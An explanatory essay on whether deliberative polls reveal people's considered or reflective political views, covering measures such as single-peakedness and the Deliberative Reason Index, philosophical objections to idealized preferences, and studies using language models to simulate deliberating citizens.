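Even a clear rise in the correlation between people's opinions would be hard to interpret, because random answering weakens correlations. Suppose the true correlation between two opinions is 0.6, but half the variation in each answer is noise. The observed correlation will be about 0.3. If people answer more carefully after deliberating and noise falls to 30 percent of the variation, the observed correlation rises to 0.42, even though people connect the two subjects no better than before.

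Party loyalty also produces constraint. A voter who copies every position from her party will have very consistent opinions without having thought about any of them. If she deliberates and decides that her party is right about immigration but wrong about the minimum wage, her opinions will look less constrained, though she has probably thought harder about them.

One reason to expect more consistency is that giving reasons may help people notice connections. Someone who wants higher taxes on the rich because the poor don't have enough to live on may realize that the same reason applies to unemployment benefits. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, tested this idea by itself. More than 4,000 British citizens gave their opinions on six political issues, and half of them first wrote out their reasons. Writing reasons had no appreciable effect on how consistent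 people's opinions were, how stable they were between two surveys, or how far people disagreed. (Consistency rose marginally in one sample but not in another.)

These respondents received no new information and met nobody who disagreed with them, so the result doesn't count against deliberation as a whole. It does qualify Goodin and Niemeyer's case for "deliberation within," because if people can improve their opinions by reflecting alone, they seem to need something new to reflect on.

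A correlation across a sample also can't show that one opinion depends on another within any person's mind. In survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022, *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*) found that changing one attitude doesn't necessarily change related ones, even among people whose opinions were consistent to begin with. A reflective view should respond when the reasons for it change, and ordinary measures of constraint don't test whether it does.

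### Ranking the options along one line

A group's preferences can be inconsistent even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three ways of generating electricity.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| Ben | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Carla | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Suppose that of three voters, Ann and Carla prefer coal to gas, Ann and Ben prefer gas to wind, and Ben and Carla prefer wind to coal. Every option loses to another by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, and it lets whoever sets the agenda pick the winner. A chairman who wants wind can hold a vote between coal and gas first, which coal wins, and then one between coal and wind, which wind wins. The political scientist William Riker argued that such problems make it doubtful whether the "will of the majority" means anything.

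Now suppose the three come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, with coal cheap and dirty, wind expensive and clean, and gas in between. Ann's ranking fits this order, because she likes options less the further they are from coal. Ben's fits too, because his favorite is in the middle. Carla's doesn't, because she ranks the middle option last. If cleanliness is what she cares about, she should prefer gas to coal. Once she does, gas beats coal with the votes of Ben and Carla, and beats wind with the votes of Ann and Ben. The cycle is gone, although all three still have their original favorites.

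Rankings that fit a common line are called "single-peaked," because each person's support rises to one peak and falls away on either side. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation brings rankings closer to this pattern. Their measure is

S = people whose rankings fit the best line ÷ everyone in the sample

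where the best line is whichever order of the options fits the most people. In the example, S rises from two-thirds to 1. Some rankings fit by luck, so S has a minimum. If nobody ranks two options equal, at least two-thirds of people will fit some line when there are three options, and at least a third when there are four.

List and colleagues had 13 sets of rankings from nine deliberative polls, including the two New Haven topics and six of the Texas polls.

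| Subject | Number of options | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property tax (New Haven) | 4 | 52% | 80% |
| Energy sources (average of six Texas polls) | 4 | 48% | 60% |
| Goals for energy policy (average of three Texas polls) | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| Passenger flights (New Haven) | 3 | 77% | 81% |
| Head of state (Australia) | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| Future of the monarchy (Britain) | 3 | 65% | 65% |

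S rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but it did not rise on average for the three subjects that had already received wide publicity. The largest rise was on revenue sharing, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. A retest effect can't easily explain that rise, because List and colleagues report that it occurred largely or entirely during the session on revenue sharing in both the morning and the afternoon groups.

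People's favorites became more varied on nine of the 13 subjects, so they did not simply come to agree. In Corpus Christi, 68 percent of those with a favorite energy source chose wind and solar power before deliberating, but no source had a majority afterwards.

The rankings could have become more orderly because participants copied the positions of politicians they identified with. List and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that S rose by 15 percentage points among the participants who knew most at the end and by 5 among the rest. But participants who know more don't always have more orderly rankings. In Australia, the participants who ended up knowing less had begun with the more orderly rankings (86 percent fitted the best line, compared with 79 percent of the others). Deliberation reduced their figure to 68 percent.

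Some of the improvement in Texas came simply from more participants having a single favorite energy source. In the Corpus Christi poll, 146 of the 216 participants had one before and 206 did afterwards. People without a favorite can't have a single peak, so they lower S. Among those who had a favorite, the share whose rankings fitted the best line fell from 58 to 54 percent, and it also fell in Abilene and Shreveport. Many people in these three polls had formed a preference, which is worthwhile, but there is no sign that they had come to share a way of looking at the choice. On revenue sharing, the same share rose from 57 to 82 percent, so the improvement there is not explained only by more people having a favorite.

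The polls had no cycles to cure, either. On all 13 subjects, one option already beat every other before anyone deliberated. (Deliberation changed which option that was on eight of them.)

A ranking that doesn't fit the line isn't necessarily a bad one. Carla might rank wind first, coal second and gas last because the coal plant already exists, while a new gas plant would have to run for 30 years to pay for itself. If she can't have wind now, she would rather keep the coal plant until wind is affordable than build a gas plant. If the others persuade her to think only about cost and cleanliness, S goes up, but the group loses a good argument.

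### Do people with similar reasons reach similar conclusions?

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) developed the Deliberative Reason Index, which, unlike constraint and single-peakedness, compares people's conclusions with their reasons. It is based on the premise that two people's policy preferences should differ about as much as their views of the issue do, so people who see an issue in much the same way should want much the same policies.

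Participants first sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue, known as considerations, by how strongly they agree with each. They then rank a small number of policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation for the considerations and another for the policies. The pair's inconsistency is

distance = |correlation on considerations − correlation on policies| ÷ √2

On a graph of the two correlations, this is the distance from the diagonal line where they are equal. The researchers combine these distances into a group score, which is higher when the distances are shorter. A group that answered at random would score about 0, and most real groups score between 0 and 1.

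Take three jurors whose views on the considerations stay the same while their policy rankings change.

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies, before and after | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and Eve | 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.7 | 0.49 → 0.07 |
| Dan and Frank | 0.2 | 0.7 → 0.1 | 0.35 → 0.07 |
| Eve and Frank | 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.07 → 0.07 |

The average distance falls from 0.31 to 0.07, so the group's score rises. Average agreement on policies stays at 0.33. Dan used to favor the same policies as Frank, who sees the issue quite differently, and now he favors the same ones as Eve, who shares most of his reasons.

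The largest rise in score, from −0.07 to 0.49, was among twelve jurors in Far North Queensland, Australia, who discussed the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They gave their views on considerations such as whether erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs and whether any development should be allowed in World Heritage areas. They also ranked policies ranging from paving the track to closing it. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed about the considerations much more than their policy rankings suggested. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had divided people who thought alike.

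Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied, by an average of about 0.11. All but three of the forums had fewer than 35 members, so most of this evidence comes from groups much smaller than a deliberative poll. There were only two control groups, with 39 people in total. In a study from Uppsala, Sweden, the control group's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 while the scores of two deliberating groups rose, which is encouraging. In an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, the jurors' score rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and the control group's from 0.43 to 0.45. The jurors mostly caught up with people who had not deliberated, and some of their gain could be mean reversion.

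Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity can't explain the higher scores. If people adopted the group's favorite policy without changing how they saw the issue, their distances would grow. This gives the score an advantage over measures of agreement. They acknowledge that conformity on both reasons and policies would raise the score, but they also found shorter distances among pairs who still disagreed about both.

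The score can still mislead, because it doesn't account for cases where a single reason is decisive. Two jurors might agree on 29 of 30 statements about the track, but one believes that nobody should build anything in a World Heritage area, whatever the benefits. That juror wants to close the road, while the other wants to pave it. The pair's distance is large even though both have reasoned well.

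A group's score can also improve because its dissenters leave. At one forum on climate change, the firmest skeptics left once they realized their views would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that the group's score improved afterward. Missing answers are a wider problem, since the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 people who took part in the 19 forums.

### What makes the score rise

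Niemeyer and colleagues found that preparing the group mattered most. They graded the forums' preparation from 1 to 5. At level 1, people started with hardly an introduction. At level 3, the organizers explained the rules of discussion, and at level 4, the participants worked out their own. The one forum at level 5 added mindfulness training. Based on the scores in *How Deliberation Happens*, the average changes for levels 1 to 5 were −0.13, 0.04, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.24. Preparation seemed to help most on complex issues. Longer forums did not have better scores.

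These averages rise steadily, but levels 1 and 5 had one forum each, and nobody assigned forums to levels at random. Organizers who put more effort into preparation may also put more effort into everything else. The two deliberating groups in Uppsala discussed the same topic, and the one with the most preparation improved only slightly more than the one that just heard the rules (0.24 against 0.19).

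Research published in 2025 added three Swiss mini-publics, making 22 in all. Scores rose significantly in 14 and fell significantly in one. Because a feature may help only in combination with others, the researchers looked for combinations of features that went with a clear rise. They found two, both involving ordinary citizens rather than people with a stake in the issue:

- a fairly simple issue and a strong influence on the final decision
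- thorough preparation, at least about three days, no vote and little influence on the decision

Plenty of time was not enough without preparation. Scores tended not to rise when stakeholders strongly influenced the decision, or when a short, poorly prepared event with little influence included a vote. At a forum in Valsamoggia, Italy, the score fell from 0.36 to 0.31 after the organizers improvised a vote. The researchers think voting encourages people to take sides early and stop weighing reasons.

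If voting has this effect, it is a worry for citizens' assemblies, which normally end in votes. But the researchers considered six features, which can combine in 64 ways, and most of those combinations don't appear among the 22 mini-publics. None of the 22 combined a vote with thorough preparation, as many assemblies do, so we don't know whether voting harms a well-prepared group.

### Do people know that they have changed?

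People who change their minds because of a good argument would probably notice. Finnish researchers checked this at two mini-publics. One was a 2006 event where 135 people spent a day discussing whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. The other was the 2012 immigration experiment with like-minded and mixed groups. Afterwards, just over a fifth of the participants at each event said that their position had changed. The table compares their answers before and after deliberating with those of the participants who said their position had not changed.

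| Average number of questions on which people... | Nuclear power (8 questions) | Immigration (14 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| switched sides, among those who reported a change | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| switched sides, among those who reported none | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| became more extreme, among those who reported a change | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| became more extreme, among those who reported none | 3.2 | 4.4 |

People had some idea that they had switched sides, but the link between reported and actual switching was weak. The people who became more extreme were less likely than others to report any change. Participants in mixed groups were no better at judging how they had changed than those in like-minded groups. At the nuclear event, half the groups wrote a joint statement instead of voting, and that made no clear difference either.

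The researchers suggest that people become more extreme without realizing it. If so, a participant can't guard against group polarization by watching for it in herself. But someone who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" has grown surer of her position and can truthfully say it hasn't changed. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, because a person who switches sides on many questions has fewer left on which to become more extreme.

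The retest effect is another explanation for the weak link, since people would be right not to describe random differences between their answers as changing their minds. In that case, the Finnish results suggest that before-and-after surveys overstate how many people changed their minds, more than they suggest that people know themselves poorly.

A person can reason well without remembering what she used to think, so awareness of the change isn't essential to a considered opinion. It matters more for Neblo's demand that opinions change for the right reasons, since there is little point in asking people why they made a change they don't know about.

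### Consistent and wrong

Suppose the Queensland jurors had read a briefing that wrongly said the Bloomfield Track was not damaging the reefs. Jurors who cared about the reefs would drop their objections to the road, and those who cared about access would keep supporting it. This false belief might well raise the group's score, because everyone's policy preferences would now match their beliefs. It might also make the rankings more single-peaked, because one fewer issue would complicate the choice.

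Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately designed their index not to judge the substance of the outcome. This lets them compare forums on different subjects without having to say which policy was right, but they can't tell whether a group with well-organized views is well informed or mistaken. To test how serious this problem is, organizers could randomly assign groups to receive either an accurate briefing or one with a plausible error, which they would correct before anyone went home. If scores rose equally in both sets of groups, the index would be measuring only how well organized the views were.

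Factual knowledge can be checked against an outside standard. On the seven quizzes that List and colleagues report, participants' average scores rose by 15 to 29 percentage points. Their considered opinions therefore come with fewer factual errors, at least on the questions the organizers asked. This is the best evidence that deliberation improves opinions as well as changing them. But people's opinions don't shift in proportion to what they learn, so we can't assume that their old opinions were based on the errors that were corrected.

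We would learn more by testing opinions against people's own aims. Luskin and colleagues describe the benefit of deliberation as giving people a better sense of which policies to favor, given their values and interests. To check this, researchers could ask participants what they most want from a policy, such as low bills or clean air, and ask experts from opposing sides which options would deliver it. They could then count, before and after deliberation, how many participants favor an option that works against their main goal, and compare the change with a control group's.

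The first three Texas polls asked people to rank both goals and energy sources, so researchers could try a version of this test on existing data, without the control group. But people's goals changed too. In Shreveport, the most popular goal before deliberation was using renewable resources, which 83 people ranked first. Afterwards it was avoiding dependence on any one resource, which 104 people ranked first. Whether a participant's choice of energy source had come to fit her goals better could therefore depend on whether researchers used her goals from before or after deliberation.

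## What can a weekend of discussion show about ideal deliberation?

Nobody has watched people deliberate under ideal conditions, so any claim about where ideal deliberation would lead has to start from what ordinary people do in a few days. Getting from a deliberative poll to people's reflective views takes an argument with four premises:

1. Limited deliberation moves opinion in a certain direction.
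2. More and better deliberation would keep moving it that way.
3. The opinion at the end of this process is the one people would endorse on reflection.
4. That opinion has authority over the one they hold now.

The evidence supports the premise about limited deliberation, at least on some questions. Opinion on sharing property tax in New Haven moved far more than a retest effect can explain, and opinion on most topics in the Texas electricity polls moved in the same direction each time. But these results are averages, so at best we can use the argument to infer the public's average reflective views, not those of any individual.

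### When half the facts are worse than none

Suppose 60 percent of a city's residents support free buses. Support falls to 40 percent when they learn that the scheme would cost far more than they had assumed, then rises to 75 percent when they learn that it would also cut traffic far more than they had assumed.

| What residents have learned | Support | Distance from the fully informed figure |
|---|---|---|
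| Neither fact | 60% | 15 points |
| The cost | 40% | 35 points |
| The cost and the benefit | 75% | 0 points |

A researcher who surveyed the public after it had learned the cost would report that support fell 20 points and might expect more deliberation to reduce it further. Yet the partly informed public is more than twice as far from its fully informed view as it was before learning the cost, even though nobody in the example reasons badly at any stage.

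Organizers of deliberative polls try to prevent this by presenting both sides' arguments, but a weekend may still get some considerations across better than others. A policy's cost is quicker to grasp than a benefit that builds up over decades. In Dallas, Democrats turned against baby bonds after people raised concerns about cost, but any benefits would come only when the newborns had grown up. The Democrats may have reached the right verdict, or they may have been only partway to a considered view, as the city's residents were at 40 percent.

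We have a little evidence about whether opinion keeps moving in the same direction. Support for climate action among the Europolis participants rose before they arrived and rose again during the event. In New Haven, the people who discussed the airport in the afternoon had become less favorable to expansion by the midpoint, then moved back slightly. Some of the Danes who deliberated about the euro changed their minds more than once. Organizers could test directly whether opinion keeps moving the same way by assigning people at random to two, six or 12 days on the same question and surveying them every other day.

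There is also a reason in principle to doubt that more discussion would keep moving opinions in the same direction. If a participant could foresee on Sunday that another week of discussion would make her support a policy more strongly, she would already have some reason to do so. A careful reasoner takes into account what she expects to learn, so further discussion should be about as likely to move her back toward her original view as further away from it.

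A weekend of discussion can be evidence of the direction in which fuller deliberation would move an opinion, even if it covers only some of the relevant considerations. Suppose 20 considerations bear on a policy, and each is independently and equally likely to raise or lower a person's support by one point. A weekend covers eight of them. Six raise her support and two lower it, so she goes home four points higher. The other 12 have a 39 percent chance of raising her support further and the same chance of lowering it. But at least nine of the 12 would have to lower it for her to end up below her original opinion, and the chance of that is only 7 percent. The chance that she ends up above it is 81 percent.

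So a weekend can be decent evidence about which direction ideal deliberation would move opinion from its starting point, even if it can't show that opinion would move further than it did that weekend. This holds only if the eight considerations are a fair sample of the 20. If the easiest ones to explain come first and mostly favor one side, the odds could be very different.

### The order in which people hear the arguments

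Covering every consideration might not be enough either, because the order in which people hear arguments could affect their conclusions. For example, a man might start at 50 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, then hear one argument for it and one against. The first argument he hears moves him 20 points, but the second moves him only 10 because by then he has a view to defend. If he hears the argument in favor first, he ends at 60 and supports the policy. If he hears the argument against first, he ends at 40 and opposes it.

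If people are like this, there may be no single answer to what they would think after hearing everything. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel describes a similar difficulty in finding out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. She might cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order, in case the first one tastes of toothpaste. Participants can't unhear an argument, but organizers can vary the order between people. They could print half the briefing documents with the case in favor first and half with the case against first, and keep the two halves of the sample in separate discussions. A large gap between the two groups' final opinions would mean that those opinions depended partly on the order of the arguments.

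The New Haven organizers had half the sample discuss the airport first and the other half discuss sharing property tax revenue first. The two halves ended with almost the same level of support for revenue sharing. That is mildly encouraging, but arguments about an airport have little bearing on property tax, so the order was unlikely to matter much.

Supporters of extrapolated volition have considered cases where the answer depends on the procedure. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how one explained this to her, the article suggests a simpler approach, such as offering all three toppings and letting her pick. The political equivalent would be to report that deliberation gives no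 definite answer and leave the question to an ordinary vote. Yudkowsky also accepted that different reasonable definitions of people's volition might lead to different stable results. He didn't much mind which one humanity got, as long as the resulting world was a good place to live. That is a sensible attitude to a choice among good futures, but it gives up the claim that there is one reflective view to discover.

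### The trouble with a fully informed self

Suppose more deliberation did lead everyone to a stable opinion, whatever the order of discussion. Philosophers who study well-being have long argued about whether such an opinion would be the person's own. On a "full information" account, what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her options, including what living with each would be like. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton developed versions of this account.

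Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. In a 2013 essay, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author set out four of his objections and applied them to extrapolated volition. The objections rest largely on the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. A fully informed adviser would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and at the end remember them all.

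Sobel objects that a life remembered among thousands of others may look very different from how it felt at the time. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Because a person's outlook changes over the years, she also has a different possible adviser for each moment, and these advisers may disagree. Finally, an adviser who had known near-perfection might think the ordinary person so limited that she would be better off dead.

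In a 1995 article, Connie Rosati made two further objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. One is that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. To appreciate how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser would need to feel for them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she has no more reason to follow this adviser than someone who hates chocolate has to order it for an imaginary self who loves it. The other objection is that such an adviser may not be able to exist. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate a life of sympathy for others, and only a different sort can fully appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity. Someone able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

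Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she couldn't exist. Norlin adds that the objections apply only to full information. An account that asks what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might escape them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the full-information version by counting a person's ideals among her motives. The tactless woman might wish she were kinder, and her adviser's advice would then reflect something she cares about. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sobel added a postscript to his 1994 article saying that it is no longer clear to him that such theories need one mind to hold so much experience.

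crazy88 and the co-author offer a different defense. A definition of a person's good has to give the right answer in every case, but extrapolated volition only has to be a reasonably accurate way of finding out what she values. They suggest simulating many versions of her, each developing along a different path, and having these versions vote and bargain like a parliament. No version would need to live every life, and the voting would settle disagreements. They concede that the members might still look down on the original person, and that choosing members at random could produce a parliament of the mad.

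I think these objections weaken the case for deliberative polls only a little, because most policy questions don't require anyone to compare whole lives. A Texan can work out what she thinks about imported electricity without living as somebody else. The objections matter more on subjects such as abortion or asylum, where people need to know, in part, what an experience is like. Ireland's assembly heard from women who had faced the decision about abortion, but listening to them for an afternoon is very different from having been in their position.

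A participant has the same friends and nearly the same values on Sunday evening as she had on Friday, so Rosati's worry that an idealized adviser could be alien to the person she advises hardly arises. But this is partly because the participant has learned so little. More knowledge and experience would bring her closer to full information and make it less obvious that the resulting view was still hers.

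### Why should anyone else defer?

Even if participants reach opinions that they truly endorse, people who disagree need a reason to give those opinions weight. The philosopher David Enoch illustrates the problem with a watch. We charge its battery because there is a correct time, which the watch might otherwise fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if people's wants determine what is good for them, it isn't obvious why their informed wants should count for more than their actual ones.

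Sobel argues that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing between. If so, a considered opinion has authority only to the extent that participants came to understand the options better.

This answer concerns a person's own informed wants, and most citizens never attend a deliberation. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, objects to asking them to accept the conclusions of those who did. Lafont calls deference "blind" when a citizen has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made after considering the relevant information. A citizen may have excellent reasons to think that a mini-public is well informed and still defer blindly, because informed people with other values could decide against everything she cares about. Lafont argues that unless the members are unanimous, an outsider has no more reason to think that the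 majority shares her values than that the minority does.

That last step seems too strong. If 65 percent of a representative sample ends up favoring a policy, a person has roughly a 65 percent chance of agreeing after the same experience, provided she knows nothing that sets her apart from the rest of the public. But people do know such things, including their party. In Dallas, average support for a $15 minimum wage among Democrats and Republicans combined ended slightly below the midpoint, although Democrats were still clearly in favor. A Democrat who stayed at home and deferred to the overall result would have adopted a position more like the Republicans' than her own party's. Organizers could reduce this problem by publishing results by participants' values and starting opinions, so that outsiders could see where people like them ended up.

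Lafont would still object, because a person can't make a conclusion her own without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose a mini-public decides to allow gene editing of human embryos. Its members may think the procedure is harmless, or that it is risky but worth the risk to save lives. Someone who accepts the decision without knowing which reason they had doesn't know what else she should now believe. Lafont also worries that if uninformed voters copied a mini-public's recommendation in a referendum, support might rise from 65 to 80 percent and give a false impression of how many people had been convinced.

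Fishkin replies that deference need not be blind, because a well-run deliberation produces reasons that outsiders can examine. He cites a Japanese deliberative poll on pensions, in which support for replacing the state system with individual investment funds fell from 69 to 29 percent as people realized that they would have to bear the investment risk. The government had to choose some pension system, and Fishkin asks why it should listen to the majority that had not thought about the question rather than the one that had. He compares doing so to convicting a defendant based on a vote the jury took before the trial. He considers mini-publics second best to a national Deliberation Day on which nearly everyone would take part.

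Lafont says she would accept a second-best method if it served the same goal, but that letting a few people decide for everyone else takes a society further from governing itself. She would use mini-publics to inform the wider public and to strengthen campaigns that are trying to change public opinion. But if voters never hear a mini-public's reasons, they will judge its recommendation on their uninformed opinions, and the benefit of the deliberation will be lost (Lafont, 2017). This may have happened in British Columbia, where most people had not heard of the assembly or the referendum.

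Fishkin has the better argument about what a government should do when it must choose between two majorities, but he does not show that a citizen who stayed at home should change her mind before hearing the reasons. Yudkowsky is as cautious as Lafont about humans who claim to know what others really want. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes over his protests. Yudkowsky thought a very powerful AI would need different precautions, but we get the poll evidence from human researchers, so his warning applies to them.

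### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three quantities for judging how far to trust an extrapolation of someone's wishes, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. Spread is unpredictability, as when a man has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would not want a banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it are.

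Deliberative polls can tell us most about spread, because researchers can repeat them. The first three Texas polls apparently showed less spread on efficiency, where average support ended up at similar levels, than on importing power. But the utilities served different towns, whose residents may have had different reflective views. An average can also stay steady while individuals' answers are close to unpredictable, as many were in the Meta forums. Opinions that are close together after a weekend might also move apart later.

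Researchers could also use polls to detect some muddle, by counting the participants who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or who favor a policy that defeats their own main goal. The muddle in the banana example is harder to detect, because people would have to live with a policy before they learned that they disliked what they had asked for. Organizers could ask participants, after a government had adopted their recommendation, whether they still wanted it.

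The obvious test of distance is to explain a poll's conclusion and the reasons for it to people who did not attend. If they readily agree, the distance was short. The Tanzanian gas experiment came fairly close to this test. Its video of arguments had no detectable effect on opinions, whereas the two-day event did, so the changes at the event probably took more than a quick explanation. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that such distance limits what an ideal adviser can reasonably want for someone. The person must be able to acquire the desire rationally, so the adviser is restricted to what it could reliably convey to her.

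A few days of discussion can't reveal much of what Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate. In one of his examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he grew into that person over the years, he would be horrified by his earlier wish. Yudkowsky rates this as a medium-distance extrapolation. A moderator can make sure that Fred hears the case against killing Steve, but can't show him his own motives or give him ten years to outgrow them. Yudkowsky also wanted to include how people would develop if they had "grown up farther together," which a weekend can't reproduce.

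The wish to be a better person can also change how predictable someone is. Yudkowsky imagines a man who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. Deciding what kind of person to be could also make hundreds of his other choices uncertain. So even if deliberative polls found very little spread, we couldn't assume there would be little at greater distances.

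### What limited evidence can still rule out

A defender of the argument can give up on predicting where ideal deliberation would end and use deliberative polls to reject bad predictions. People often say that the public would agree with them if it knew the facts, and a weekend is long enough to test that claim. A reformer in 1994 might have said that Britons would abandon harsh punishment once they learned how many people their country already imprisoned. The Manchester participants learned this and became more lenient, but most still wanted the death penalty back. The reformer could answer that longer reflection would change their minds, but that is a different claim and would need new evidence.

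Polls are also more useful as warnings than as instructions. Yudkowsky argued that distance and spread should weaken the case for "do this" much faster than the case for "don't do that." Suppose there were an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. Steering the world toward one particular outcome should take broad agreement, and avoiding one should take less.

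The Japanese pension poll is a good argument for this approach. Most of the support for a change that would be hard to reverse disappeared once participants looked at it closely. That is a good reason to wait, even for someone who doubts that the participants had reached their reflective views. The poll can't show what a fully informed public would want, because another week of study might have revealed advantages in private funds that nobody had mentioned, as in the example of the buses.

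Disagreement after a weekend also doesn't show that people's reflective views have little in common. Organizers choose contested questions, since there is no point in assembling 500 people to discuss something they already agree on. Arbital similarly distinguishes wishes that nearly everyone would share on reflection, such as not being killed by a runaway machine, from preferences about things like pizza toppings, on which an AI should leave people alone. Most deliberative polls cover matters somewhere between the two, such as how to generate electricity or whom to tax, so their results are a poor guide to how much people would agree on other questions.

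## Do simulated citizens change their minds as real ones do?

A deliberative poll covers a few dozen questions and takes months to organize, while a chatbot meets questions of value all day long. One user asks it about abortion, and another wants a joke that many people would find racist. Companies mostly decide by themselves how their models should respond. Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, suggested a way to involve the public. Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, wanted to train language models on records of people deliberating, so that the models could simulate deliberation on questions no real group had discussed. The plan has four steps:

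1. Collect questions of value, such as how a chatbot should handle a borderline request.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about them, with an AI assistant to help with the facts, and record what they say and decide.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background.
4. Give copies of the model different backgrounds, have them deliberate about a new question, and combine their conclusions by a vote or some other rule.

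Leike estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas a dollar's worth of computing in 2023 could already simulate a discussion lasting tens of hours. He imagined a button next to every ChatGPT answer that users could press if they objected to it. This would start a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the discussion or join in, and could send the case to human reviewers if the simulated citizens rejected the answer. Leike did not want to replace real mini-publics, and thought people should always take part in important decisions.

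He thought the best test of such a system was whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones, though this was also the most expensive test. He expected it to be especially hard to get simulated participants to learn about a new topic and change their minds during the discussion.

### Real deliberators and ideal ones

Researchers can use simulated citizens to predict considered opinions, such as what several hundred South Koreans would say about nuclear power after three days together. They can also try to estimate reflective views by simulating citizens who know more and think longer than any real group could. Holding the event would test a prediction of considered opinions, but researchers have nothing to compare with simulated reflective views.

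Leike mostly had considered opinions in mind. He described his proposal as a concrete step toward Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but he wanted the system to represent the values of people alive today. If people's moral views changed, developers would record new deliberations and retrain the model. The system's moral progress would therefore be no faster than that of humans, which he counted as a drawback.

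Leike also discussed making simulated citizens deliberate better than real ones, for example by having them act smarter and more thoughtful. But people often change their values as they get more education and learn to think more critically, so a smarter simulated citizen may no longer speak for the original person. Developers could also make simulated citizens more willing to cooperate with groups they would normally avoid, but Leike acknowledged that this would make the simulation less faithful.

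### Speaking for someone else

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to stand in for particular people. They argue that a representative doesn't have to use the same words as the person it represents. What matters is whether the group's decision suits its members as well as if they had spoken for themselves:

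gap = expected approval with the real participants − expected approval with their representatives

Jarrett and colleagues used data from groups of three to five people in Britain, each of which considered a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Every member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted a statement that it predicted they could all accept. The members critiqued the draft, and the model revised it. Jarrett and colleagues gave other models further training on the critiques of 1,828 people, then had them write critiques on behalf of 462 different people about new questions. When these replaced the real critiques, the revised statements lost little or no expected approval. Critiques from models without the further training made the statements significantly worse.

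This is encouraging, but the task is easier than simulating a deliberative poll because the representative had already read the participant's opinion. One participant, for example, supported a wealth tax but repeated an earlier warning that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model wrote a critique that agreed with the draft but said the tax should not make people leave the country, a point probably taken from the participant's opinion. The members of a group also never saw one another's opinions or critiques, and the researchers did not test whether anyone's opinion changed.

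The approval figures came from another model that predicts how much people will agree with a statement. Jarrett and colleagues recommend asking real people instead. They say they trained the representatives for simulation, not to take over human responsibility for decisions.

### Personas from America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested directly whether models change their answers as people do. For each of the 526 participants in America in One Room, they created a persona agent, a language model instructed to answer as a person with a given profile. The profiles had 13 attributes, including party, age, race, education and income. The model answered each question once with only the profile and again after also reading a balanced briefing, without seeing its earlier answer.

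GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of the questions, and the other three models answered 20 questions for 100 personas each. Wali and Tayyab focused on five statements about "those people," meaning supporters of the other party. Averaged across the five statements, real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile by 0.50. For three models, the personas' hostility fell five to seven times as much as real participants' did: by 1.04 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.36 for Gemini and 1.42 for Llama 3.3. DeepSeek V3's personas barely changed, becoming 0.02 points more hostile.

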